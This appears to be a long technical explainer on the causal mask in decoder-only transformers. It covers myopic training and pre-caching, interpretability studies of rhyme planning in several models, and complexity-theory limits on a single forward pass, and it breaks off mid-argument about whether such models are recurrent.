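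Causal2Vec keeps the mask. It uses a bidirectional encoder with 110 million parameters to condense the text into a single token, then places that token before the text, where every later position can attend to it. On 56 tests, the method averaged 64.9 with Llama 2 7B, against 64.1 for LLM2Vec, which removes the mask. With Mistral-7B it scored 66.1, against 65.9 for the best competing method without a mask. The differences are small, so for embeddings the mask seems to be a minor handicap that developers can work around.

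### Did the mask win on quality or on cost?

For generating text, keeping the causal mask has worked better for both quality and speed. Yao's GPT-2 Medium reached a perplexity of 28.7 when trained as a diffusion model and 18.9 when trained on the same data as an ordinary causal model. The ordinary model also did better on all four of the other tests Yao and colleagues ran. Diffusion can be faster, but the fastest diffusion models covered here all kept causal attention.

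Evidence on quality mostly favours processing the prompt with free attention, provided that the model has trained with it. This evidence includes the gap-filling models of 2022 and *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025), which reports that encoder-decoders adapted from Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 beat the originals at every size on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The advantage was larger after instruction tuning, although the decoder-only models did better on some other tasks. Dream's results also support this, since it performs about equally well whether the passage or the question comes first.

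A prefix model allows free attention within the prompt and applies the causal mask only to the answer. It can still use a key-value cache while it writes, because the prompt is complete by then. However, it learns from only half as many tokens in pretraining, and it cannot reuse its cache when the prompt grows, which happens with every new message in a conversation. In the PaLM example with 1,920 cached tokens of conversation and 64 new ones, the network would have to process all 1,984 positions instead of 64, or 31 times as many. Developers could keep the cache by letting tokens attend freely within each message but not to later messages, which amounts to a causal mask between messages instead of between tokens.

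## Preparing for words not yet written

The causal mask does not prevent a decoder-only model from preparing for words it has not yet written. The hidden state at *bat* in "She put the bat back in its cage" cannot depend on *cage*, but a position can compute something from the tokens so far for later positions to use. Someone who hears "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a couplet can think of *rabbit* before hearing the second line. The mask allows a network to compute a rhyme at the same point.

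### Where the incentive comes from

Training lowers the total penalty for a text, $L = \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_n$, where $\ell_j$ is the penalty for the prediction at position $j$. To do so, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the penalty changes with each number in the network. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state at position $i$ in some layer. Later positions can attend to it, so it affects their penalties as well as its own:

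$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}$$

Positions before $i$ contribute no terms, because the mask keeps $h_i$ from affecting their predictions. A text of 64 tokens has 64 pairs in which a hidden state affects the prediction at its own position and 2,016 in which it affects a later one.

Suppose that computing a rhyme at the end of a line takes up capacity and raises the penalty there by 0.01, but lowers the penalty at each of ten later positions by 0.005. The total penalty falls by 0.04, so training favours computing the rhyme even though it makes the next-token prediction at the end of the line worse.

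Preparing for later words doesn't get around the mask. The gradient depends on the later tokens of the training text, but it only changes the parameters. A trained network can therefore only prepare for continuations that were common after similar beginnings in training.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a hidden state may be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes information at one position because later positions will need it, although it does not help predict the next token. Breadcrumbs are information that the network computes because it helps predict the next token, and that also turns out to be useful later. For example, a network that works out 144 at the second *twelve* in "Twelve times twelve, as every child knows, is" is pre-caching, since the next token is a comma. If the network represents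 the topic as arithmetic, that information is a breadcrumb, because it helps prediction at almost every position.

### Cutting the gradient

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues trained models without the sum over later positions. This "myopic" training holds the hidden states at earlier positions fixed when computing the gradient of $\ell_j$. Position $j$ can still attend to those states and use any breadcrumbs in them, but training no longer optimizes the states at earlier positions to be useful at later ones.

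They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a random switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer at position $n$ is $x_n$ when the switch is off and the sum of the sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. Position $n$ never uses the sine of its own number, but later positions may. An efficient network computes one sine at each position in its first layer and adds up ten stored sines in its second. A network that hasn't computed the sines in advance must compute all ten at once when the switch comes on.

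Normally trained two-layer transformers learned the efficient method. With the switch always on, their error was 0.0074, compared with 1.26 for the myopic version, which did no better than always answering zero. The normally trained models still computed the sines in advance when $p$ was only 0.01, although each sine then had a 90% chance of never being needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$).

The difference was much smaller with ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens.

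| Training | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 94% of that reduction (1.93). Breadcrumbs therefore account for nearly all the benefit. Another model was trained only to predict the next token, using the normal model's hidden states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so freeing a position from any need to prepare for later ones helped very little.

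The myopic GPT-2 did better than the normal one at the start of a text but fell behind as the text got longer, so 64 tokens may be too few to show the full benefit of pre-caching. The gap also grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, which Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. That result is harder to interpret because they started from models that had already been trained normally, so the myopic versions may have been losing methods they already had, which is different from never learning them.

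### Features that no later position needs

A network can also compute something at a position where it helps neither the next prediction nor any later one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, attribute this to all positions using the same parameters. If tracking an open quotation mark helps at some positions, the parameters trained to do it there will also do it elsewhere.

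For a hidden state $h_i$, the gradient splits into three parts that sum exactly to it. The direct part runs through $h_i$ to the prediction at position $i$. The pre-cached part runs through $h_i$ and then, by attention, to predictions at later positions. The shared part bypasses $h_i$ and comes from the parameters' use elsewhere.

One of their small tasks shows why the pre-cached part matters. The first half of each text consists of random tokens, and the second half repeats whichever token most often followed *A* in the first half. A two-layer model can solve this only if positions in the first half record whether the previous token was *A*. That record doesn't help predict the next token, which is random, and myopic models never learned the task. More generally, a myopic model can fail to learn a method that needs two rounds of attention if the first round doesn't help predict the next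 token.

They also trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. It learned to represent squares even when they made no difference to the next legal moves. For those squares, the direct part had no measurable influence, but the pre-cached part (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) did. The shared part seems to have had more influence, so finding an apparently useless feature in a model is not enough to establish pre-caching.

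In tiny language models trained on children's stories, the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training. That gap of 0.76 is six times GPT-2's, although these models were much smaller. The texts and training differ, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but size alone evidently does not determine how much a model gains from pre-caching. The myopic models still represented parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as the normal ones, but pre-caching was involved in a feature for how far into the story a passage was.

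Rofin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2 2B, an already trained model. They removed its features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that most influenced later predictions were less useful than others for guessing up to five tokens ahead. They take this as strong evidence that a model's ability to anticipate ordinary text comes from breadcrumbs. However, their test used a linear map on mixed text, so it would give little evidence about cases where the form of the text fixes a later word in advance.

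### The rabbit and the carrot

The first line of a rhyming couplet determines how the second must end. Hanna and Ameisen use "forward planning" for cases where an internal representation causes a particular word or concept to appear later. In backward planning, that representation also changes the words in between so that the planned word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent *Austin* as early as *Texas*, but this would not be backward planning, because the model would write *is* anyway.

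Planning in this sense only partly overlaps with pre-caching. A planned rhyme that already affects the next word helps the model predict that word, so it could be a breadcrumb. The rhyme experiments alter the hidden states of trained models, which can show what a stored rhyme does but not which part of the gradient led the model to store it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the carrot line, and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it chose *rabbit*, they built an approximate copy of it with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for *rabbit* and *habit*.

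They tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model ended the line in *habit* and replaced the word *like* with phrasing that suited the new ending. Injecting a feature for *green* produced lines that ended in *green* but no longer rhymed. The injection worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting *rabbit* or *green* made the line end in the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model originally ended the second line with *night*, but with *green* injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

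The result surprised the researchers, who had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). But it comes from selected examples. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the copy lacked the right features or because the model did not always plan. Across all kinds of prompts, the method gave them satisfying explanations about a quarter of the time.

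The same carrot line gave a different result in Gemma-2-2B. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a planning feature. It had to point towards a specific later token, and suppressing it early had to remove that token and change both the next token and at least one word in between. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. Features for *habit* affected the output only at the last step, where cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined.

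Gemma did meet the conditions in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for the token *1* was already active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting key. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning ahead and choosing tokens without a plan within the same set of tasks, and even from one token to the next.

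### Where the rhyme is stored

A model can rhyme without preparation by looking back at *grab it* when it reaches the end of the second line. To show preparation, researchers have to find information about the rhyme somewhere other than at the word that sets it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for it in fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

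They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break. In the larger models of all three families, probes predicted the rhyme better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, however, probes trained to predict a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies.

Because a probe shows only that information is present, Ma and Rui tested whether the model uses it by replacing the hidden states at a single position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. If the first line ended in *fright*, for example, they copied in the states from a version that ended in *fear*. They counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. The table gives the rates for some of the models, with the states replaced in all layers at once.

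| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the effect moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads did most of the copying between the two positions. Replacing only what these heads copied from the rhyme word switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, close to the 63% for replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair.

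The high rates at the rhyme word are weak evidence of planning. In the early layers, the state at *fright* represents little more than the word itself, so replacing it with the state for *fear* is much like editing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that. For most of these models, the results fit a simpler method, which is to look up the rhyme word when the model has to produce a rhyme.

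### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

The harder test is whether the words leading up to the rhyme are there to make it fit, and two 2026 studies disagree. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports such an effect in all 23 open models tested, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found no strong effect in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, including the 8 and 14 billion parameter versions, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement.

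Both studies steer the model, adding to or subtracting from its hidden states to push it towards another rhyme. Maar and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for first lines ending in one sound from the average for another sound, scaled up the difference, and added it at a single position. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the sound of *light*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

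To test whether a line's wording prepares for its rhyme, they deleted the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the model fill in that word again. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" came from a couplet whose first line ended in *brick*. If the model now supplies *trick*, the wording itself favours the rhyme, since *brick* is no longer there. In every model, the original rhyme came up more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

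At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen steered the model towards a new rhyme, then let it write a new second line. They removed the last word from both the new second line and the original one and, with the steering still on, compared how often the model completed each line with the new rhyme. The two rates were about equal, so the new wording was no better than the old at leading to the new rhyme.

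Maar's measure therefore detects any tendency of the wording to favour the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen's detects only what the wording adds when the model can still take the new rhyme from the steered first line. A small effect could easily show up in the first measure and disappear in the second. A large effect probably would not disappear entirely, because steering produced the new rhyme in only about 40% of cases even in the larger models, which left room for better wording to help.

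Each measure also has a weakness. A model may end a line at a point where a rhyming word happens to fit. A line cut off there would favour the rhyme even if the rhyme had not influenced any earlier word, which could raise Maar's rates with or without steering. Hanna and Ameisen chose the rhyme features for steering automatically and report missing a good share of them, so their steering towards the new rhyme may have been incomplete. Without steering, the original rhyme came up in nearly 100% of cases after the original line and in about 60% after the steered one. The difference looks like an effect of wording, but the higher figure is inflated because they kept only couplets that rhymed in the first place.

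The evidence best fits preparation over a few words rather than a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 14B completes a couplet and found little sign of planning through most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line for the rhyme. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as *night* was active slightly earlier, before the phrase *in the night*. Adding such features while the model continued simple stories sometimes produced whole phrases that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma2 9B, where two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect and mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

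### Planning and model size

Some planning needs to reach only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between *a* and *an* before it writes *accountant*. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose *a*. Larger models did gradually better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose *an* in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, strengthening the features for the coming noun made *an* much more likely, so these models had part of the mechanism.

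Given a prompt such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog", because they did not use the number in time to choose the verb.

Maar and colleagues found planning of this kind in much smaller models. They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and, at the end of the question, steered the model towards the other noun. The article shifted to match in all 23 models. Their test was easier, however, because they kept only questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly, and they began each prompt with two solved examples that included the article. They also measured whether steering moved the choice between *a* and *an*, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model got it right unaided. Apparently, an upcoming noun can influence the article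 in a model with 1 billion parameters, but not reliably.

Planning for a specific word, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, seems harder than planning for a sound. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards either *light* or *night*, which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This difficulty may partly explain why Nainani's test, which looks for a specific planned token, found nothing in the carrot couplet.

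Size alone does not make a model use the rhyme information at the line break, since Gemma-3 27B used it and Llama-3.1 70B did not. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also worked well in Gemma2 9B, which has about an eighth of the parameters of the Llama model. Something in the Gemma models' design or training must matter too. One difference is that Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

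Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn both to represent the coming word and to adapt the text to it, and how it should adapt the text differs from task to task. Models learn simpler ways of lowering the loss first. Ordinary training may also weaken the pressure to plan, because the model always predicts the next token from the real text. A model that gives *an* a low probability is penalized for that one token, and then predicts *accountant* with *an* already in place. A model that trains on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. They did not test this idea.

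Instruction tuning seems to strengthen planning. In Maar's study, instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on the planning measures than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B matched the tuned version on programming tasks that needed no planning but did worse on those that did. Since the base model already planned in some cases, they conclude that tuning refines the ability rather than creating it.

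No experiment of this kind has covered a dense model as large as PaLM. Llama-3.1 70B, the largest open model in these studies, has about an eighth of PaLM's parameters.

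## How much one pass through the network can compute

The planning experiments measured what trained models compute before they write the next token, while theorists have asked what any decoder-only transformer could compute in one forward pass, whatever its parameters. PaLM 540B has 118 layers regardless of input length, and attention runs once per layer, so information can move between positions at most 118 times in one pass. This limits computations in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

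### A chain of lookups

Suppose a prompt contains, in this order, a table of every teacher's room on each day, a table of each pupil's teacher, the name *Ben* and the word *Monday*. The task is to give the room where Ben's teacher is on Monday. The network must identify the teacher, Ada, before it can look up her room. At the position of *Monday*, this takes three layers. Attention fetches *Ben* in the first, finds Ada in the pupil table in the second, and uses Ada and Monday together to find the room in the third.

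Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, analyse this task for a chain of $L$ tables. A small network with $L+1$ layers can solve it. With $L$ layers, the network has to be far larger. If it has $H$ heads of length $d$ and stores each number in $p$ bits, it fails on texts of $n$ tokens whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

The product $Hdp$ is roughly the number of bits that attention can deliver to one position in one layer. The proof bounds only this flow of information and needs none of the unproven assumptions that earlier results for multi-layer networks relied on.

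However, the bound applies only to texts far longer than any used in practice. PaLM's 48 heads of length 256, with 16-bit numbers, give $Hdp = 196{,}608$. Even for a single-layer network of that width, where the exponent is 1/16, the theorem applies only to texts of more than $10^{84}$ tokens. More layers raise the threshold. The theorem describes how the required size grows with the length of the text, but does not identify a task at which PaLM would fail.

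The proof depends on the causal mask. The row "Ben: Ada" comes after the room table, so the network could look up Ada's room there in advance (pre-caching). But *Monday* comes last, so the row cannot attend to it and would have to store Ada's room for every possible day. The theorem makes the number of days too large for that. Without the mask, every row could attend to *Monday*, and the network could join neighbouring tables in pairs, then join the results, and so on. Joining eight tables this way takes three rounds, while a small decoder-only network needs nine layers. In general, the number of layers an encoder needs grows with the logarithm of $L$.

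Some recent models have layers that compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, but these do not make up for missing attention layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to networks that mix compressing layers with full attention. For two tables, three layers of full attention are enough, but one layer of full attention followed by 4,096 compressing layers is not, if the network is small relative to the text.

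### Parity, circuits and TC0

Parity is a simpler problem and a good test of the theory. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can read the digits in order and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, which takes one step per digit.

The work can also be done in parallel by a circuit, which is a network of gates that each take some yes/no inputs and produce one yes/no output. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) $k$ of its inputs are 1. For a string of 1,000 binary digits, two threshold gates for each odd number $k$ can check whether there are at least $k$ and at most $k$ ones. An AND gate combines each pair to check for exactly $k$ ones, and one OR gate combines the 500 results to check whether the number of ones is odd. The circuit has 1,501 gates, but the longest path through it has only three. A longer string needs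 more gates, but the length of that path stays the same.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of this kind can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. AC0 is the smaller class of problems solvable under the same restrictions with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is in TC0 but provably not in AC0.

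Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers of limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. They translate each layer into a constant-depth circuit, which needs threshold gates to average values across many positions. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth. The result holds with or without a causal mask.

The main assumption is that each value inside the network has at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text length, which is about enough to give every position its own number. The feed-forward part must also be computable with little memory. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is more restrictive than logarithmic growth. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the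 Expressive Power of Transformers*, a fixed number of bits shrinks the class to AC0, which does not include parity.

Assuming that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, the theorem rules out an exact general method for solving systems of linear equations and for several kinds of logical inference and planning. Most complexity theorists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so a network may still solve short cases perfectly. They also do not cover a model that takes its own output as input.

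Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from parallelism. A transformer can train on all positions at once because no position has to be processed before another, but such a design cannot carry out long chains of dependent steps. They conjecture that any equally parallel architecture has a similar limit, and call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also mention, without evidence, that the restriction might help training by ruling out unsuitable solutions.

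### What a chain of thought adds

A model can get around the limit by writing tokens, because the next forward pass starts again from the first layer with those tokens in its input. To track whether the number of 1s in the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 is odd or even, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", and each word requires only the previous word and one more digit. Chen and colleagues show that a single-layer network is enough for the school example if it writes down each intermediate result.

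How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out three cases for an input of $n$ tokens.

| Written steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | Little or nothing beyond one pass |
| Proportional to $n$ | About 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as parity |
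| Polynomial in $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

With polynomially many passes, the model can solve only problems solvable in polynomial time, because each pass itself takes polynomial time. It can solve all of these problems by imitating a Turing machine, a formal model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token the model writes records one step of the machine. To work out which symbol the machine reads next, attention adds up the recorded movements to find the current place on the tape, then retrieves the symbol written at the most recent earlier step at that place.

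This construction uses a slightly unusual transformer in which each head divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, layer normalisation can apply to part of the hidden state, and a position may not attend to itself. The upper limits hold without these changes. The theorem counts steps without considering how much computation they take, and a million forward passes of a model like PaLM would be far too much computation for a 1,000-token question. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a model that writes the right steps.

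### Star-free languages

For some simplified transformers, theorists can say exactly what one pass can and cannot do. They treat a task as a language, meaning a set of strings, and the network has to decide whether its input belongs to the set. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies networks with hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on one position. A strict causal mask lets each position attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. The networks have no position embeddings, and the answer comes from the last position.

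These networks recognise exactly the star-free languages. A star-free language is a set of strings that can be built from single symbols using three operations: taking the union of two sets, joining strings from one set to strings from another, and taking all strings outside a set. The usual operator for unlimited repetition, written as a star, is not allowed.

The language $(ab)^*$, which contains *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on, is star-free even though this expression for it uses a star. A string belongs to it if it does not start with *b*, does not end with *a*, and contains neither *aa* nor *bb*. Two layers can check this. In the first layer, each position attends to the one just before it and records an error if the two symbols match. The first position can be identified because it has no earlier position to attend to, and it records an error if its symbol is *b*. In the second layer,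 the last position checks that neither it nor any earlier position has recorded an error, and that its own symbol is not *a*.

The language $(aa)^*$, which contains the strings of *a*s of even length, is not star-free. In a long string of *a*s, all positions have the same hidden state before the first layer. After one layer, only the first position differs from the rest, because it had nothing to attend to. Each further layer can make one more position differ. In a network with ten layers, every position from the eleventh onwards has the same state, so the network must give the same answer for 100 *a*s as for 101.

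Adding layers still helps with other tasks. Three layers are enough to recognise strings that contain three *a*s in a row once all *c*s are deleted, but two are not. Position embeddings also help. If they mark positions as odd or even, the last position can compute whether the length is even, so the model can recognise $(aa)^*$. The model still cannot compute parity with the repeating position embeddings that Yang and colleagues analyse.

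These networks cannot recognise any more languages when some heads can attend to later positions. This is consistent with the advantage Chen and colleagues found for encoders, because the star-free result allows any number of layers, while theirs takes the number of layers into account.

### When a position can attend to itself

The ordinary causal mask, which is not strict, makes hard-attention networks weaker. They can recognise only those star-free languages in which doubling a symbol in place never changes whether a string belongs. They can't recognise $(ab)^*$, which contains *ab* but not *aab*, but they can recognise the language of one or more *a*s followed by one or more *b*s, repeated any number of times.

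When each position can attend to itself, a second *a* right after the first always ends up with the same hidden state. The two start out identical. In each layer, the second can attend to the same states as the first, plus its own, which duplicates the first's. The best match for both is therefore the same state, so they remain identical. Under a strict mask, the second *a* can attend to the first but not to itself, and the first has no *a* immediately before it, so the two can differ.

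The result holds only without position embeddings, so it does not show that real models cannot tell *ab* from *aab*. RoPE, for instance, makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that a start marker has a similar effect for ordinary softmax attention, because the network can then measure what fraction of the tokens so far are *a*.

### Rounding as a limit

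Hard attention is a simplification, because real heads spread their weight over many positions. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats softmax attention as computers carry it out, with a fixed number of bits and sums taken from left to right. The paper again leaves out position embeddings.

For a given query, a head keeps two running sums as it goes through the text, one of the exponentials of the scores and one of the values multiplied by those exponentials. Its output is the second sum divided by the first. If each sum is stored in a fixed number of bits, it can take only finitely many values, so the head has a finite memory of the text, however long the text is.

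The sum of the exponentials never falls, because every term is positive, and rounding eventually stops it from growing. In the common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so if every token adds 1, the sum stops there. The other sum then settles as well when the same input keeps repeating. A memory that settles this way cannot keep alternating between "even" and "odd", as computing parity requires. Nowak and colleagues show that this limit carries over from single heads to whole networks, so these transformers recognise only star-free languages. They cannot compute parity for strings of every length, whatever their depth, width or number of heads.

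How the software handles very small terms also affects what a head can compute. A term can be too small to change the first sum and still change the second. If the software ignores such terms in both sums, a head can add items to its memory but never remove them. It can then record that a symbol has occurred, but not which of two symbols came last. Heads with a sliding window of one position can supply some of this information about recent tokens.

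Nowak and colleagues also prove that softmax networks of this kind can recognise every star-free language, but only if the parts between the attention heads may compute any function on their finite sets of values. The negative result does not need that assumption, but it does assume the network has no position embeddings, since unlimited position information could let a network recognise languages that no machine with finite memory can recognise.

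### What training finds

All these theorems concern whether suitable parameters exist. Even when they do, training may fail to find them. For example, researchers have constructed softmax transformers that compute parity, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, could not train a network to compute it even for strings of eight digits.

Their network had four layers, a width of 256 and RoPE, and was trained on up to 65,536 examples. There are only 256 strings of eight digits, so a network could in principle memorise the answers. But its accuracy on its own training data ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% over five runs, when guessing gives about 50%. A lack of suitable parameters cannot explain this. A more likely cause is that training gets no benefit from a partial solution to parity. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a network that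 uses only seven of the eight digits does no better than guessing.

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with what transformers did on 19 tasks, including parity, finding the majority symbol, matching brackets, adding binary numbers and following links in a graph. In one experiment, they trained small networks separately on each task, with inputs of up to 256 elements. In another, they trained networks on inputs of up to 32 elements and tested them on longer ones. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off.

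The table gives the number of correct predictions for four of the theories. C-RASP describes networks whose attention can only count how many earlier positions have a given property. The last row is a baseline that labels every task as hard.

| Theory | Small networks (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
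| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

None of the theories fits all the results, and the crude rule predicts the pretrained models' results better than any of them. TC0 predicts poorly because it is only an upper limit. It doesn't rule out 17 of the 19 tasks, and small networks failed to learn nine of those. The star-free theory and C-RASP score as well as they do partly because they classify most of the tasks as hard (11 and 12, respectively).

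Under the star-free theory and AC0, finding the majority symbol should be impossible, because hard attention cannot average over a whole text. But the small networks learned it and kept working on inputs eight times as long as those they had trained on. C-RASP wrongly classifies as hard the task of finding a previous occurrence of a symbol and copying what came next, because it has no way to search for a matching earlier token.

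Other failures depended on how the networks were trained. Small networks could not learn to tell whether a graph contains a given link until training gave them feedback on every link instead of only the final answer. On binary addition, their accuracy rose with more data and varied widely from run to run. Position embeddings also mattered, but no single kind worked best on every task.

At the largest size, 128 elements, the pretrained models reliably solved only two of the tasks. They failed to find the majority symbol, which small networks had learned to do. Their broader training apparently did not give them every method that a transformer can learn from examples of a single task. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size, as expected if written steps help overcome the limits of a single pass. Pretraining can also improve reasoning without written steps. In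 *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at this kind of reasoning.

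## Whether such a model is feedforward or recurrent

A decoder-only model can overcome the limits of a single pass by writing tokens and reading them back, and researchers disagree about whether this makes it recurrent. Phuong and Hutter describe transformers as deep feed-forward networks, while Katharopoulos and colleagues titled their paper *Transformers are RNNs* (recurrent neural networks). The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) defines recurrent models by their state, an internal summary of the sequence so far that feedback connections update with each new item. It classes transformers as stateless because they don't build such a summary and need the whole sequence each time.

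### The argument that it is feedforward

The argument has three premises:

1. Within a forward pass, each layer takes its input only from the layer below.
2. Under the causal mask, each position takes its input only from itself and earlier positions.
3. A network is recurrent only if a result can return to the part that produced it, or to an earlier part, and change what happens there.

A forward pass is not recurrent, because by design information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and never from later tokens to earlier ones. For example, the hidden state that layer 40 produces at the third token can affect only layers 41 and above, at the third token and later ones.

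The third premise is harder to apply than it looks, because any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be redrawn without loops. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes this "unrolling", which makes one copy of the network for each step and passes each copy's results to the next. A recurrent network that reads 100 tokens becomes a feedforward network of 100 copies, so a diagram without loops is weak evidence that the network is not recurrent. The distinction depends on where earlier results arrive. In the unrolled network, everything computed at token 3 is available when the copy for token 4 starts. In a transformer, what layer 40 computed at token 3 is available at token 4 only from layer 41 upwards.

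### The argument that it is recurrent

This argument also has three premises:

1. When the model generates text, each token it outputs becomes part of its next input.
2. A causal attention layer is equivalent to a network that updates a state one token at a time.
3. A network is recurrent if its later processing takes its own earlier output or state as input.

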